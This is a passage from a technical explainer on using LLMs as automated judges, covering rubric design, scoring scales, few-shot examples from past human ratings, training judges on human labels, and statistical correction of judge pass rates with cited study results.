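After several rounds of revision, a rubric can become long, and it is tempting to split it up or let software improve it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five approaches:

- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt.
- **Metaprompting:** an LLM first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
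- **List of items:** the judge checks each required item separately, and the results add up to a score.
- **Criteria decomposition:** an LLM divides the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the lowest error on a set of practice examples.

The researchers tested these methods on school essays, responses to harmful requests, long biology answers and records of AI agents ordering DNA. Experts had already graded all of them. The table shows the mean absolute error of one judge, GPT-4.1, against the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale. The "split rubric" column shows results for decomposition on the essays and responses to harmful requests, and for the list of items on the other two.

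| | Single rubric | Split rubric | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was clearly better on harmful requests and DNA orders, but on the other two tasks at least one of the elaborate methods did about as well. RAND's headline result is that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares the main judges with weaker models that also used the single rubric, so it reflects the choice of model more than the choice of rubric.

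Some of the elaborate prompts may also have been faulty. On the DNA task, four of the five judges had the same error, 18.8%, after prompt optimisation. On harmful requests, four of the five had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% after metaprompting. Different models rarely make identical mistakes, so these prompts may have pushed the judges towards the same score. Dev and colleagues suggest that optimisation fitted the prompts too closely to the practice examples, which an LLM had written. Human labels might have given better results.

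Splitting the rubric helped some weaker judges. On the biology answers, the list of items reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, from 26.3% to 15.5%. A single rubric can also be long; the biology rubrics listed up to 22 items per question.

RAND also compared GPT-4.1, using the single rubric, with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was 3 to 4 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays. On biology it was 1.5 to 5 points lower, depending on the statistical method, and the smaller estimate could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much. Three people per task are too few to represent lay raters in general.

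The five judges were all models from 2024 and early 2025, and four were from OpenAI. None was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Newer judges may handle elaborate prompts better, but the results still support starting with one complete rubric and adding steps only if they reduce errors on held-out human labels.

In an earlier test by Shankar and colleagues, a smaller set of better-chosen checks also did better on LLM-written product descriptions. Four checks based on criteria the researchers had chosen caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, however, both approaches caught only a third of the bad outputs, so having people choose the criteria did not guarantee a useful judge.

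*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions also tended to make a judge's scores steadier when the prompt varied. That makes the judge more reliable, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Choosing a scale

A rubric that asks for scores also needs a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, on subjects such as toxicity, moral choices and summary quality. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one set is consistently higher.

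Agreement between the students' average scores and the LLMs' was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The best scale varied with the task. On MT-Bench it was 0–10, with agreement of 0.570 compared with 0.517 on 0–5. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, though, so differences of this size may not be meaningful. The choice of judge mattered much more. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for the small model Mistral 7B.

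So 0–5 is a reasonable default, but the study did not test whether a judge does better with only a few scores to choose from, because raters could give fractions such as 3.5 on every scale.

Keeping the same scale throughout matters more. When the LLMs scored MT-Bench answers on both 0–5 and 0–10, each model's agreement with itself averaged only 0.73. A team that changes its scale halfway through has to rerun the judge and collect new human labels on the new scale, rather than just double the old scores.

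## What happens when past human ratings are put in a judge's prompt?

Besides a rubric, which describes good and bad answers in general terms, an evaluator can show the judge outputs with the ratings people gave them before asking it to grade a new one. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and prompting without examples zero-shot prompting. The judge's weights stay the same, so the evaluator can swap the examples at any time. Whether the examples help depends on which outputs the evaluator chooses and who rated them.

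### Giving each sentence its own examples

Most few-shot judges get the same few examples for every item. Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, gave the judge different examples for each sentence it graded. Their approach, the Specialist method, suits translation research because developers test one system after another on the same sentences. It works as follows:

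1. Several existing systems translate every sentence in the test set. For each sentence, one professional marks the errors in all the translations, with a type and a severity for each error. Different sentences can have different raters.
2. The new system translates the same sentences.
3. For each sentence, the evaluator gives the judge the original, the earlier translations with the rater's marks, and the new translation without marks.
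4. The judge lists the errors in the new translation. The evaluator then moves on to the next sentence and its own set of examples.

Take an invented case. The German sentence "Der Arzt hat ihr das Autofahren vorerst untersagt" means that the doctor has forbidden her to drive for the time being. Three older systems have translated it, and a rater has marked their errors:

| Earlier translation | Rater's marks |
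|---|---|
| "For now, the doctor has advised her against driving." | "advised her against": major mistranslation |
| "The doctor has forbidden her to drive forever." | "forever": major mistranslation |
| "The doctor has forbidden her the driving for now." | "the driving": minor, awkward |

The new system's output is "For now, the doctor has recommended that she not drive." It contains none of the marked phrases, but the first example shows that turning a ban into advice is a major error, so the judge has good reason to mark "recommended". The examples also suggest that this rater accepts "for now".

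Finkelstein and colleagues compared the judge's marks with the rater's, character by character. Precision is the share of the judge's marked characters that the rater also marked, and recall is the share of the rater's marked characters that the judge found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the rater marks "recommended" (11 characters) and the judge marks "has recommended" (15, counting the space). Precision is 11/15, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.85, or 85 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the judge marks the right characters but gets the severity wrong, those characters count for half.

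### Results and controls

The researchers tested the method on translations from the 2023 and 2024 WMT competitions, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Professionals had already rated all the systems, so the researchers treated each system in turn as the new one and took the examples from the others. For the 2023 data, this gave the judge 11 examples for each English-to-German translation and 14 for each Chinese-to-English translation. The table shows average F1 across language pairs.

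| | WMT 2023 | WMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET, a smaller model trained on human error marks | 33.5 | 16.2 |
| Gemini, examples from mixed sentences | 34.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini, examples from one other sentence, same rater | 27.1 | 20.0 |
| Specialist: Gemini, examples from the same sentence, same rater | 51.6 | 35.6 |

XCOMET was the best existing tool for marking translation errors, but it had no ratings of the test sentences. The judge with mixed examples is a fairer comparison for the Specialist because its examples came from the same pool of ratings, shuffled. On the 2024 data, this judge beat XCOMET by 8 points, so about two fifths of the Specialist's 19-point lead over XCOMET did not depend on matching examples to sentences.

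Three examples per sentence were enough to outperform XCOMET on the 2023 data. Scores kept rising up to 7 examples for English to German and 12 for Chinese to English. Adding examples from other sentences didn't improve them further. With GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, same-sentence examples raised F1 by 13 to 18 points over mixed ones, so the effect isn't limited to Gemini.

The control with one other sentence tests whether the Specialist succeeds just because it sees many translations of a single sentence, or because it learns the rater's general habits, such as strictness. The judge in this control had both advantages but scored lower than the judge with mixed examples, so neither can explain the Specialist's success.

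Another possibility is that the judge simply copies the rater's marks. Finkelstein and colleagues tested this with a program called the Parrot, which marks every phrase in the new translation that the rater marked in the examples. In the driving example, it would mark nothing. On the 2023 data, the Parrot scored 27.6 for English to German and 36.5 for Chinese to English, compared with the Specialist's 45.7 and 57.5. Only about a quarter of the characters it marked in German were errors, because a phrase that is wrong in one translation can be right in another.

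The Parrot rules out word-for-word copying as the full explanation, but the judge could still be copying more loosely. In a further test, the researchers removed from the examples any marked phrase that was also a true error in the new translation, and any translation identical to the new one. The Specialist's scores fell to 38.3 and 50.7, still above XCOMET's 32.7 and 34.3. The judge can adapt what it is shown, but about two thirds of the errors it reported still matched, contained or formed part of a marked phrase in the examples.

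### Accuracy or imitation?

In nearly all the Specialist's results, the same person supplied both the examples and the marks that counted as correct. The exception is English to Spanish in the 2024 data, where translations of the same sentence could have different raters. Three different professionals had rated each 2023 translation, so Finkelstein and colleagues could keep the sentences and translations the same and change only the rater who supplied the examples. The table shows how well each version agreed with the first rater.

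| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, same sentence, same rater | 45.7 | 57.5 |
| Judge, same sentence, different rater | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| Judge, one other sentence, same rater | 22.9 | 31.3 |
| Judge, mixed sentences and raters | 31.5 | 37.8 |
| Second professional rater | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Third professional rater | 38.5 | 39.2 |

The judge lost nearly all of the benefit when the marks on the same sentence came from a different rater, doing only about as well as it did with mixed examples. To do better, it needed the same rater's marks on the same sentence. Suppose the rater in the driving example had marked "for now" as too casual each time it appeared. The judge would probably mark it in the new translation too, and the rater would agree, but another professional might see nothing wrong with it.

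Most of the Specialist's extra agreement with human raters looks like imitation of the first rater, who supplied its examples. A judge that had become better at finding real errors should agree more with every competent rater, but the Specialist's agreement rose mainly with the first. It agreed with that rater more closely than the other two professionals did, but this doesn't show that it is better than a human rater. All three raters came from the same pool of professionals, so there is no reason to treat the first one's marks as the truth and the others' as mistakes.

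A smaller test supports this reading. Eight raters had all marked the same 270 Chinese-to-English translations. The judge agreed most with the rater whose examples were in its prompt, and it agreed with the others about as much as they agreed with each other.

Imitating a rater can still be useful. If a strict rater marks every system's translations, the strictness largely cancels out when a developer compares the systems. Finkelstein and colleagues also argue that one careful rater is often a better model than several careless ones. But a quirk cancels out only if it affects all systems equally. A rater who dislikes free translations will penalise the systems that translate most freely, and a judge that imitates this rater will penalise future systems for the same reason.

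The researchers also tried combining the second and third raters' marks in the examples. For Chinese-to-English translation, this raised recall from 41.3% with the second rater's marks alone to 53.9%, but lowered precision from 36.7% to 29.9%. They suspect that many of the extra marks were real errors that the first rater had missed. That is plausible, but false alarms would also lower precision. Telling the two apart would require marks that several experts had agreed on.

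The system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) tries to imitate a particular rater, so its prompt includes about 16 to 35 of that person's past ratings. By contrast, the judge in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information, gets several people's notes on two other responses to the same request. It is told to treat these notes as guidance because the annotators may disagree or miss a leak.

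### Later work on translation

The organisers of the 2025 WMT competition chose new and harder passages, which had no earlier ratings for a Specialist to use. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that LLM judges were the best at ranking whole systems, but older measures that compare a translation with a reference did better on individual passages.

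Marking errors remained difficult. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports that in 2025 the best automatic systems had a character-level F1 of 9 to 13, compared with 47 for people. These scores aren't directly comparable with the Specialist's 51.6, because the texts and the rating method had changed. But they suggest that marking errors in general was still unsolved, despite the Specialist's success on familiar sentences. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's own entry, which relied on changing a model's weights.

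In *Beyond Prompts*, the most detailed later study of examples, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark the errors in each of 600 English-to-Russian translations. They then gave GPT-5.2 examples from other sentences, with marks from different sources. F1 here counts whole marked phrases, so it is not directly comparable with the figures above.

| Examples in the prompt | F1 |
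|---|---|
| None | 39.3 |
| Marks from WMT's own raters | 37.0 |
| Marks from a single expert | 38.8 |
| Two examples with marks that several experts had agreed on | 44.8 |
| For comparison: one expert against another | 45.5 |

The WMT raters' marks made the judge worse. These raters had found only 12% of the errors that the experts marked in the 600 translations, so the judge probably learned from their examples to overlook errors. The researchers chose the two best examples to cover a wide range of error types and severities. Using more than two made little difference on average.

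This result is less likely to be due to imitation. Popov and colleagues compared the judge with two experts separately and averaged the results, so copying one person's quirks would have helped it little. The Russian examples also worked about as well as German or Chinese ones when the judge graded translations in those language pairs, which suggests that the judge learned from them what counts as an error in general. But the judge was still worse than the experts at choosing the better of two translations. It was right 64% of the time, up from 57% without examples, while one expert matched another's choice 75% of the time.

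Almaghout and colleagues found that examples did not improve their judges' agreement with people, and they ran their main tests without any. They also found that both people and LLMs did very badly at recognising long passages with no errors. In its latest competition, WMT (2026) made detecting error-free passages a separate task.

### Few-shot judges in other fields

Finkelstein and colleagues also tried the Specialist method on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of general questions. It did no better than shuffled examples, which had already made the judge agree with people more often than people agreed with each other. Different people had rated the answers to each question, so the judge had no consistent rater to follow.

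Tests from 2026 in other fields mostly use the same examples for every item, and several are very small. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, built a judge for ChatInvent, an AI assistant for chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five experts scored ChatInvent's answers to 30 questions on four qualities, such as completeness. The researchers drew examples from 20 of the questions and tested the judge on the other 10. The final prompt contained eight examples.

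Agreement with the experts' majority verdict rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a measure that gives half credit for a score one step away. With 10 questions and four scores each, the gain amounts to moving five of the 40 scores one step closer to the experts'. The 30 questions also came from a set of 100 that consisted of 20 originals and their rewordings, so a test question could resemble one in the prompt. The examples may well have helped, but a test this small can't show by how much. (RAND's less successful experiment with the same software, DSPy, searched for better wording instead of adding experts' examples.)

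Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, had even less data, with 30 documents from ten human rights cases and one expert's verdicts as the standard. The judges decided whether passages from a case were enough to show a violation. Each prompt included the expert's verdicts on four other documents. With these examples, kappa rose from −0.03 to 0.20 for Gemma and fell from 0.40 to 0.30 for Llama. The 95% interval for Gemma's score with examples runs from −0.15 to 0.53, so these results don't show whether examples help.

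Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *UDHRBench*. They asked four judges whether chatbots' answers were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compared the verdicts with human labels on 3,356 answers. The few-shot prompt had four examples, two acceptable and two not. The rates in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | False-pass rate, no examples | False-pass rate, four examples | False-fail rate, no examples | False-fail rate, four examples |
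|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21% | 23% | 7% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 19% | 9% | 6% |
| Fanar, from Qatar | 74% | 55% | 1% | 3% |

The examples made Fanar stricter and the other three slightly more lenient. Raad and colleagues conclude that examples mainly change how strict a judge is. This fits Grok, whose total number of mistakes barely changed. But Gemini's total fell from 393 to 351, so the examples also made it slightly more accurate. Fanar's figures cover only about 2,200 answers, because its safety filter blocked the rest.

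An evaluator who looked only at overall agreement would have missed the small rise in false passes for three of the judges. If the purpose is to catch violations, that rise makes those judges slightly worse. The labels also have limits. Two of the study's authors wrote the questions and labelled the answers, and the test left out answers they considered partly acceptable.

The choice of examples can be more systematic. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses 97 stories with human ratings, sets aside a fifth of them as possible examples and tests the judge on the rest. A clustering program picks examples with different patterns of scores for the prompt.

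### When old ratings stop helping

The Specialist method can grade an output only if people have already rated other outputs for the same input. It would suit a company that tests every new version of its chatbot on the same 500 questions, but it can't grade conversations with customers, because each one is new. Popov and colleagues put the cost of professional marking at about $4.90 per translation. At that price, rating three systems' translations of 500 sentences would cost roughly $7,300. That is reasonable if the developer reuses the ratings for dozens of later versions, but hard to justify for a single test.

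Reuse also preserves the rater's mistakes. If the rater overlooked a wrong date in five earlier translations, the prompt contains five examples in which that date appears correct. The judge may then accept it in every later system's translation. Agreement is usually measured against the rater's marks, so this error would count as a success.

Past ratings may also not prepare a judge for new kinds of errors. Finkelstein and colleagues took the examples and the translations to be graded from the same year's competition, so they tended to resemble each other. For English to German, the prompt contained an average of 0.5 examples identical to the translation being graded. A system built three years later might make errors that appear in none of the examples. Lavie and colleagues mention two that came with LLM translators: answering in the wrong language and adding unnecessary text. The Specialist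 also tended to do worse on the best systems, which are the ones developers most need to compare.

A more demanding test would put one professional's ratings of old systems in the prompt, then have that rater and a second professional, whose ratings are not in the prompt, rate a much newer system on the same sentences. If the judge agreed much better with the first rater than with the second, the difference would show how much of its apparent accuracy came from imitating the first.

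## What does training a judge on human labels add?

An LLM judge has to read the rated examples in its prompt again for every answer it grades. Training lets it learn from thousands of human labels in advance and stores the result as numbers, so the prompt can stay short. The main methods differ in how many numbers they change:

| Method | What training changes | Numbers changed in a judge with 8 billion weights |
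|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt tuning | A few vectors placed in front of the prompt | About 131,000 for 32 vectors |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the existing weights | Usually millions |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 8 billion |

Reinforcement learning can adjust any of these numbers, but it uses a different training signal. The judge writes its own reasoning and receives a reward when its verdict matches the human label.

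### Soft prompt tuning

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers) before processing it. Soft prompt tuning adds vectors that don't correspond to any word and adjusts them until the model gives the desired answers. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used this method to train judges of online shopping chatbots. Their dataset, FairBotBench, has 9,615 chatbot turns for training and 1,941 for testing. Three people scored each turn from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, with 5 as the best score. The judges were trained to predict the average of the three people's scores, rounded to a whole number.

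The researchers used four open models, two from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family, and trained 32 vectors for each model and quality. All the models' own weights stayed frozen. The judge received the vectors, a short rubric and the conversation turn, and had to output the human score. Training minimised this loss:

L(P) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | P, x, earlier parts of y)

P is the set of vectors, x is the text of the prompt, and y is the human score followed by an end marker. If the human score is 4 and the judge gives "4" a probability of 0.2, that digit adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts this to 0.22.

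Janusko and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha's chance level is calculated by pooling the judge's scores with the human scores and pairing them at random. The version for ordered scores counts a 1 versus a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 versus a 5. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

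Training raised alpha in all 12 combinations of model and quality. For the smallest Qwen model, it rose from −0.76 to 0.75 on bias and from −0.75 to 0.74 on toxicity. The larger Qwen model (9 billion parameters) beat two models hosted by OpenAI, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities.

### How much of the gain came from learning?

The alpha of −0.76 came mostly from a gap between the judge's scores and people's, rather than from the judge ranking answers backwards. The untrained Qwen models gave most turns a 1 or 2 for bias and toxicity, while people's scores centred on 3 for bias and on 4 and 5 for toxicity. If a judge always gives 1 and people always give 5, the two scores for every answer disagree, but two scores drawn at random from the pool disagree only about half the time. Alpha is then 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, even though the judge hasn't ranked any answer above another. The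 larger Llama model did partly reverse the toxicity scale, and flipping its scores raised alpha from −0.54 to 0.39.

Better instructions corrected much of the poor result on toxicity without any training. When the researchers replaced the short rubric with the longer guideline that the human raters had used, alpha rose from −0.40 to 0.76 for the larger Qwen model and from −0.54 to 0.64 for the larger Llama. Training brought that Llama model to 0.75, averaged over three runs, so the guideline alone produced about nine tenths of that improvement. On bias and personalisation, the guideline helped some models and hurt others.

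The hosted models received only the short rubric, so they might have done better if they had also received the guideline. The comparison also favours the trained judges because Janusko and colleagues tried two starting points for the vectors and reported whichever did better on the test set.

As a control, the researchers put random vectors in front of the prompt. These sometimes improved the worst baselines, apparently because any disturbance could stop a model from repeating the same few scores. But the trained vectors did better in nearly every case. A judge that gives every answer the same score also can't get an alpha much above 0, so the trained judges with alphas near 0.75 must have been telling good answers from bad ones.

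The toxicity vectors also helped on ToxiGen, a separate set of 940 texts unrelated to shopping. Alpha improved for all four models, reaching 0.62 for the larger Qwen and 0.41 for the larger Llama. Three of the four models had negative alphas before training, again with the short rubric, so part of the improvement may come only from using the scale correctly. A team considering training should first give the judge the raters' full guideline and measure any gain from training against that baseline.

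### Larger changes need more labels

Janusko and colleagues did not compare soft prompts with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds a trained correction to some of them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which contains 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can build the correction by multiplying a 4,096 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 4,096 matrix, so it trains only about 131,000 numbers.

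*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train judges to choose the better of two answers. The labels came from 17 public datasets and included AI preferences and benchmark verdicts as well as human preferences. It also tested reweighting, which leaves the judge unchanged. Instead, the judge compares the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and a simple statistical model learns from the labels how much weight to give each one. The table shows how often the judges trained with LoRA and those using reweighting matched labels kept out of training.

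| Judge | Untrained | LoRA, 256 labels per dataset | Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | LoRA, all labels | Reweighting, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

With 256 labels per dataset, or about 4,350 in total, LoRA made two of the four judges worse. With all of the roughly 37,500 training labels, it beat reweighting on three of them. Cao and colleagues suggest that a preference label shows which answer won but not why, so LoRA has little to learn from when labels are scarce. Reweighting has fewer parameters to learn, but the full version takes 174 model calls to compare one pair of answers, because the judge compares them on each attribute twice, once in each order.

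In *AutoMetrics*, a study aimed at teams with fewer than 100 human ratings, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that LoRA performed poorly. They used it to train ModernBERT-large, a much smaller model than the usual LLM judge. On four of five tasks, the trained model's rankings correlated with people's at only 0.04 to 0.08, lower than those of GPT-4o mini with an ordinary prompt.

### Rewarding the right verdict

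Reinforcement learning for judges usually gives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the reasoning that led to a reward more likely. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *J1* that their judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck their conclusions.

But a judge can earn the reward for a bad reason. If people preferred an answer because it was accurate and the judge chose it because it was long, the reward is still 1. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, using a dataset in which people had explained each preference in a sentence or two. During training, the model predicted each word of its reasoning both with and without the human explanation, and learned to make its predictions without the explanation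 more like those with it. The best version trained on only 30% of the word positions, mainly those where the explanation had made the model consider more possible words.

Hong and colleagues tested both methods on two benchmarks that they had not used for training. With a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, learning from explanations gave 81% accuracy on chat and 79% on factuality, compared with 74% and 72% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on one of the two mathematics tests, with 87% against 84%. This makes sense, since raters usually prefer a mathematical answer because it is correct. Asking raters for a one-sentence explanation therefore seems worthwhile when quality is subjective. Even so, the best trained judge averaged 82.5% over the two benchmarks, two points below Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from 2025 that the researchers prompted but did not train.

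### Do trained judges work outside their training task?

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, argued that fine-tuning turns a general model into a narrow classifier. They ran four fine-tuned judges on each other's tests. One judge, Prometheus, was trained to score single answers. On its own test, its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to pick the better of two answers on another judge's test, it was right only 25% of the time. Scoring the answers separately raised this to 54%, far below GPT-4's 84%.

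The judges also often preferred a wrong answer that looked better. On four sets of such pairs, they chose the right answer 17% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 did so 64% to 77% of the time. Changing the prompt to ask specifically about factual errors or toxicity had little effect on two of the judges.

Three of these four judges had learned from labels written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the study is better evidence about narrow training than about human labels. But using human labels doesn't remove the problem. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) reports that translation metrics trained on human ratings lose much of their accuracy on biomedical texts.

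Training a judge on many tasks at once helps. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) gathered 5.3 million human judgments on 102 tasks from earlier studies and rewrote every task in the same format, with instructions, context and the human verdict. They then fine-tuned PaLM-2-24B, a Google model with 24 billion weights, on this data to produce FLAMe, a family of general judges from Google. FLAMe's versions beat the commercial judges of the time on 8 of 12 benchmarks, and 11 of the 12 were not used in training. On RewardBench, which tests how well a judge chooses between answers, the best version scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o.

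Developers have since moved towards judges that reason before giving a verdict. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) trains on reasoning that led to correct verdicts and also rewards the final verdict. According to *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), reinforcement learning is so expensive and unstable that most recent judges learn one task from little data. The paper trains its own judges on many tasks, as FLAMe did, but with a method simpler than reinforcement learning.

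Newer tests confirm part of Huang and colleagues' warning. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older models' answers to mathematics questions and found that every judge did worse on newer models' answers. Outdated training data was part of the cause, because retraining on newer answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points. Newer models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. The retrained judges remained about as good on the older answers. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions missing from their training data.

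Whether training helps also depends on the judge's size. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, fully fine-tuned judges on a large set of answers scored by GPT-4 and tested them on FLASK, a different set with human scores. Training improved the 8-billion-parameter models but could make the 70-billion-parameter models worse, and the larger models without this training did best. The larger models may have learned GPT-4's scoring habits in place of their own better judgment.

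Huang and colleagues' description is therefore too strong for trained judges in general. Hong and colleagues' judges, FLAMe and the ToxiGen results all show some transfer to new material. But a test drawn from the same data as the training set will usually overstate how well a judge works on other data. It is safer to keep a whole topic or chatbot out of training and test on it, then test again whenever the chatbot changes.

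### What an average leaves out

Janusko and colleagues trained their judges on rounded averages of people's scores, so the judges learned to be equally confident whether people agreed or disagreed. For example, bias scores of 3, 3 and 3 average to 3, and so do scores of 1, 3 and 5, where one person saw strong bias and another saw none.

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, trained judges on the individual ratings. The judge assigns a probability to every score, and for ordered scales the penalty is

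S = Σₖ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])²

Here F(k) is the probability the judge gives to a score of k or lower, y is one person's rating, and the last term is 1 if that rating is k or lower and 0 otherwise. On a scale from 1 to 5, k runs from 1 to 4. The table gives the average penalty for two invented judges.

| Judge's prediction | People give 3, 3, 3 | People give 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 3 | 0 | 1.33 |
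| One third each for 1, 3 and 5 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The judge does best by being certain when people agree and spreading its probabilities across ratings when they don't. A loss based only on the average rating can't reward this, because people who agree and people who disagree can produce the same average.

Lyu and colleagues kept the judge's weights frozen and trained a small correction to its internal activity at one layer. Across 14 benchmarks, the distance between the judge's predicted distribution of ratings and the human distribution fell from 0.565 to 0.352, where 0 means identical. A LoRA version reached 0.338 but trained about 88 times as many parameters. Predicting the spread of ratings also raised the judge's correlation with average human scores from 0.45 to 0.58. However, the corrections transferred poorly between benchmarks.

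Reinforcement learning may make disagreement harder to predict, since it usually rewards a single correct verdict. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning to similar models trained without it. The reasoning models predicted the split in human labels better in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on items where people were sharply divided. These were general models rather than trained judges, but the result is a reason to check a judge separately on divisive items.

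Three ratings give only a rough idea of how a larger group would divide, so *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) also trains the judge on slightly altered versions of the observed distribution of ratings. Individual ratings preserve disagreement between people, but they leave out any other score that the same person would have found reasonable, so they don't resolve rating indeterminacy.

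## How can a small set of human labels correct a judge's scores?

Even a well-trained judge makes mistakes. If evaluators only need a system's average score, they can correct it using the judge's errors on the calibration set, without changing the judge. This correction doesn't identify which of the judge's other verdicts are wrong.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. If half of a chatbot's answers are good, the judge passes 90% of the good half and 30% of the bad half, so it reports a pass rate of 60%. In general:

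judge's pass rate = true pass rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true pass rate) × false-pass rate

Solving this for the true pass rate gives the correction:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

In the example, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.50. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is using the results of an imperfect test.

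The same judge would report a score of 84% for a chatbot if 90% of its answers were good, and 36% if 10% were good. It overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones, so the differences between them look smaller than they are.

The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero. The judge in the report's first worked example passed eight of ten bad answers and failed 9% of good ones. If it passes 90% of a much larger set of outputs, the corrected rate is also 90%. But that figure is unreliable because a single label can change it so much. It would be 0% if the judge had passed nine of the ten bad answers, and 95% if it had passed seven.

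Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore recommend reporting the corrected rate with an interval that covers two sources of uncertainty: the limited number of outputs the judge graded, and the limited number of human labels behind its error rates. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² g(1 − g)/m₁] / (1 − f − g)²

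Here p is the judge's pass rate on n outputs, θ is the corrected rate, and f and g are the false-pass and false-fail rates. The calibration set contains m₀ bad answers and m₁ good ones. With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 40% to 60%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 57% to 63% and exclude the true value of 50%.

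Lee and colleagues adjust their interval slightly for small samples. In their simulations with these same error rates, it contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time, as it should. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at the few pass rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Correcting GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the human ones. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

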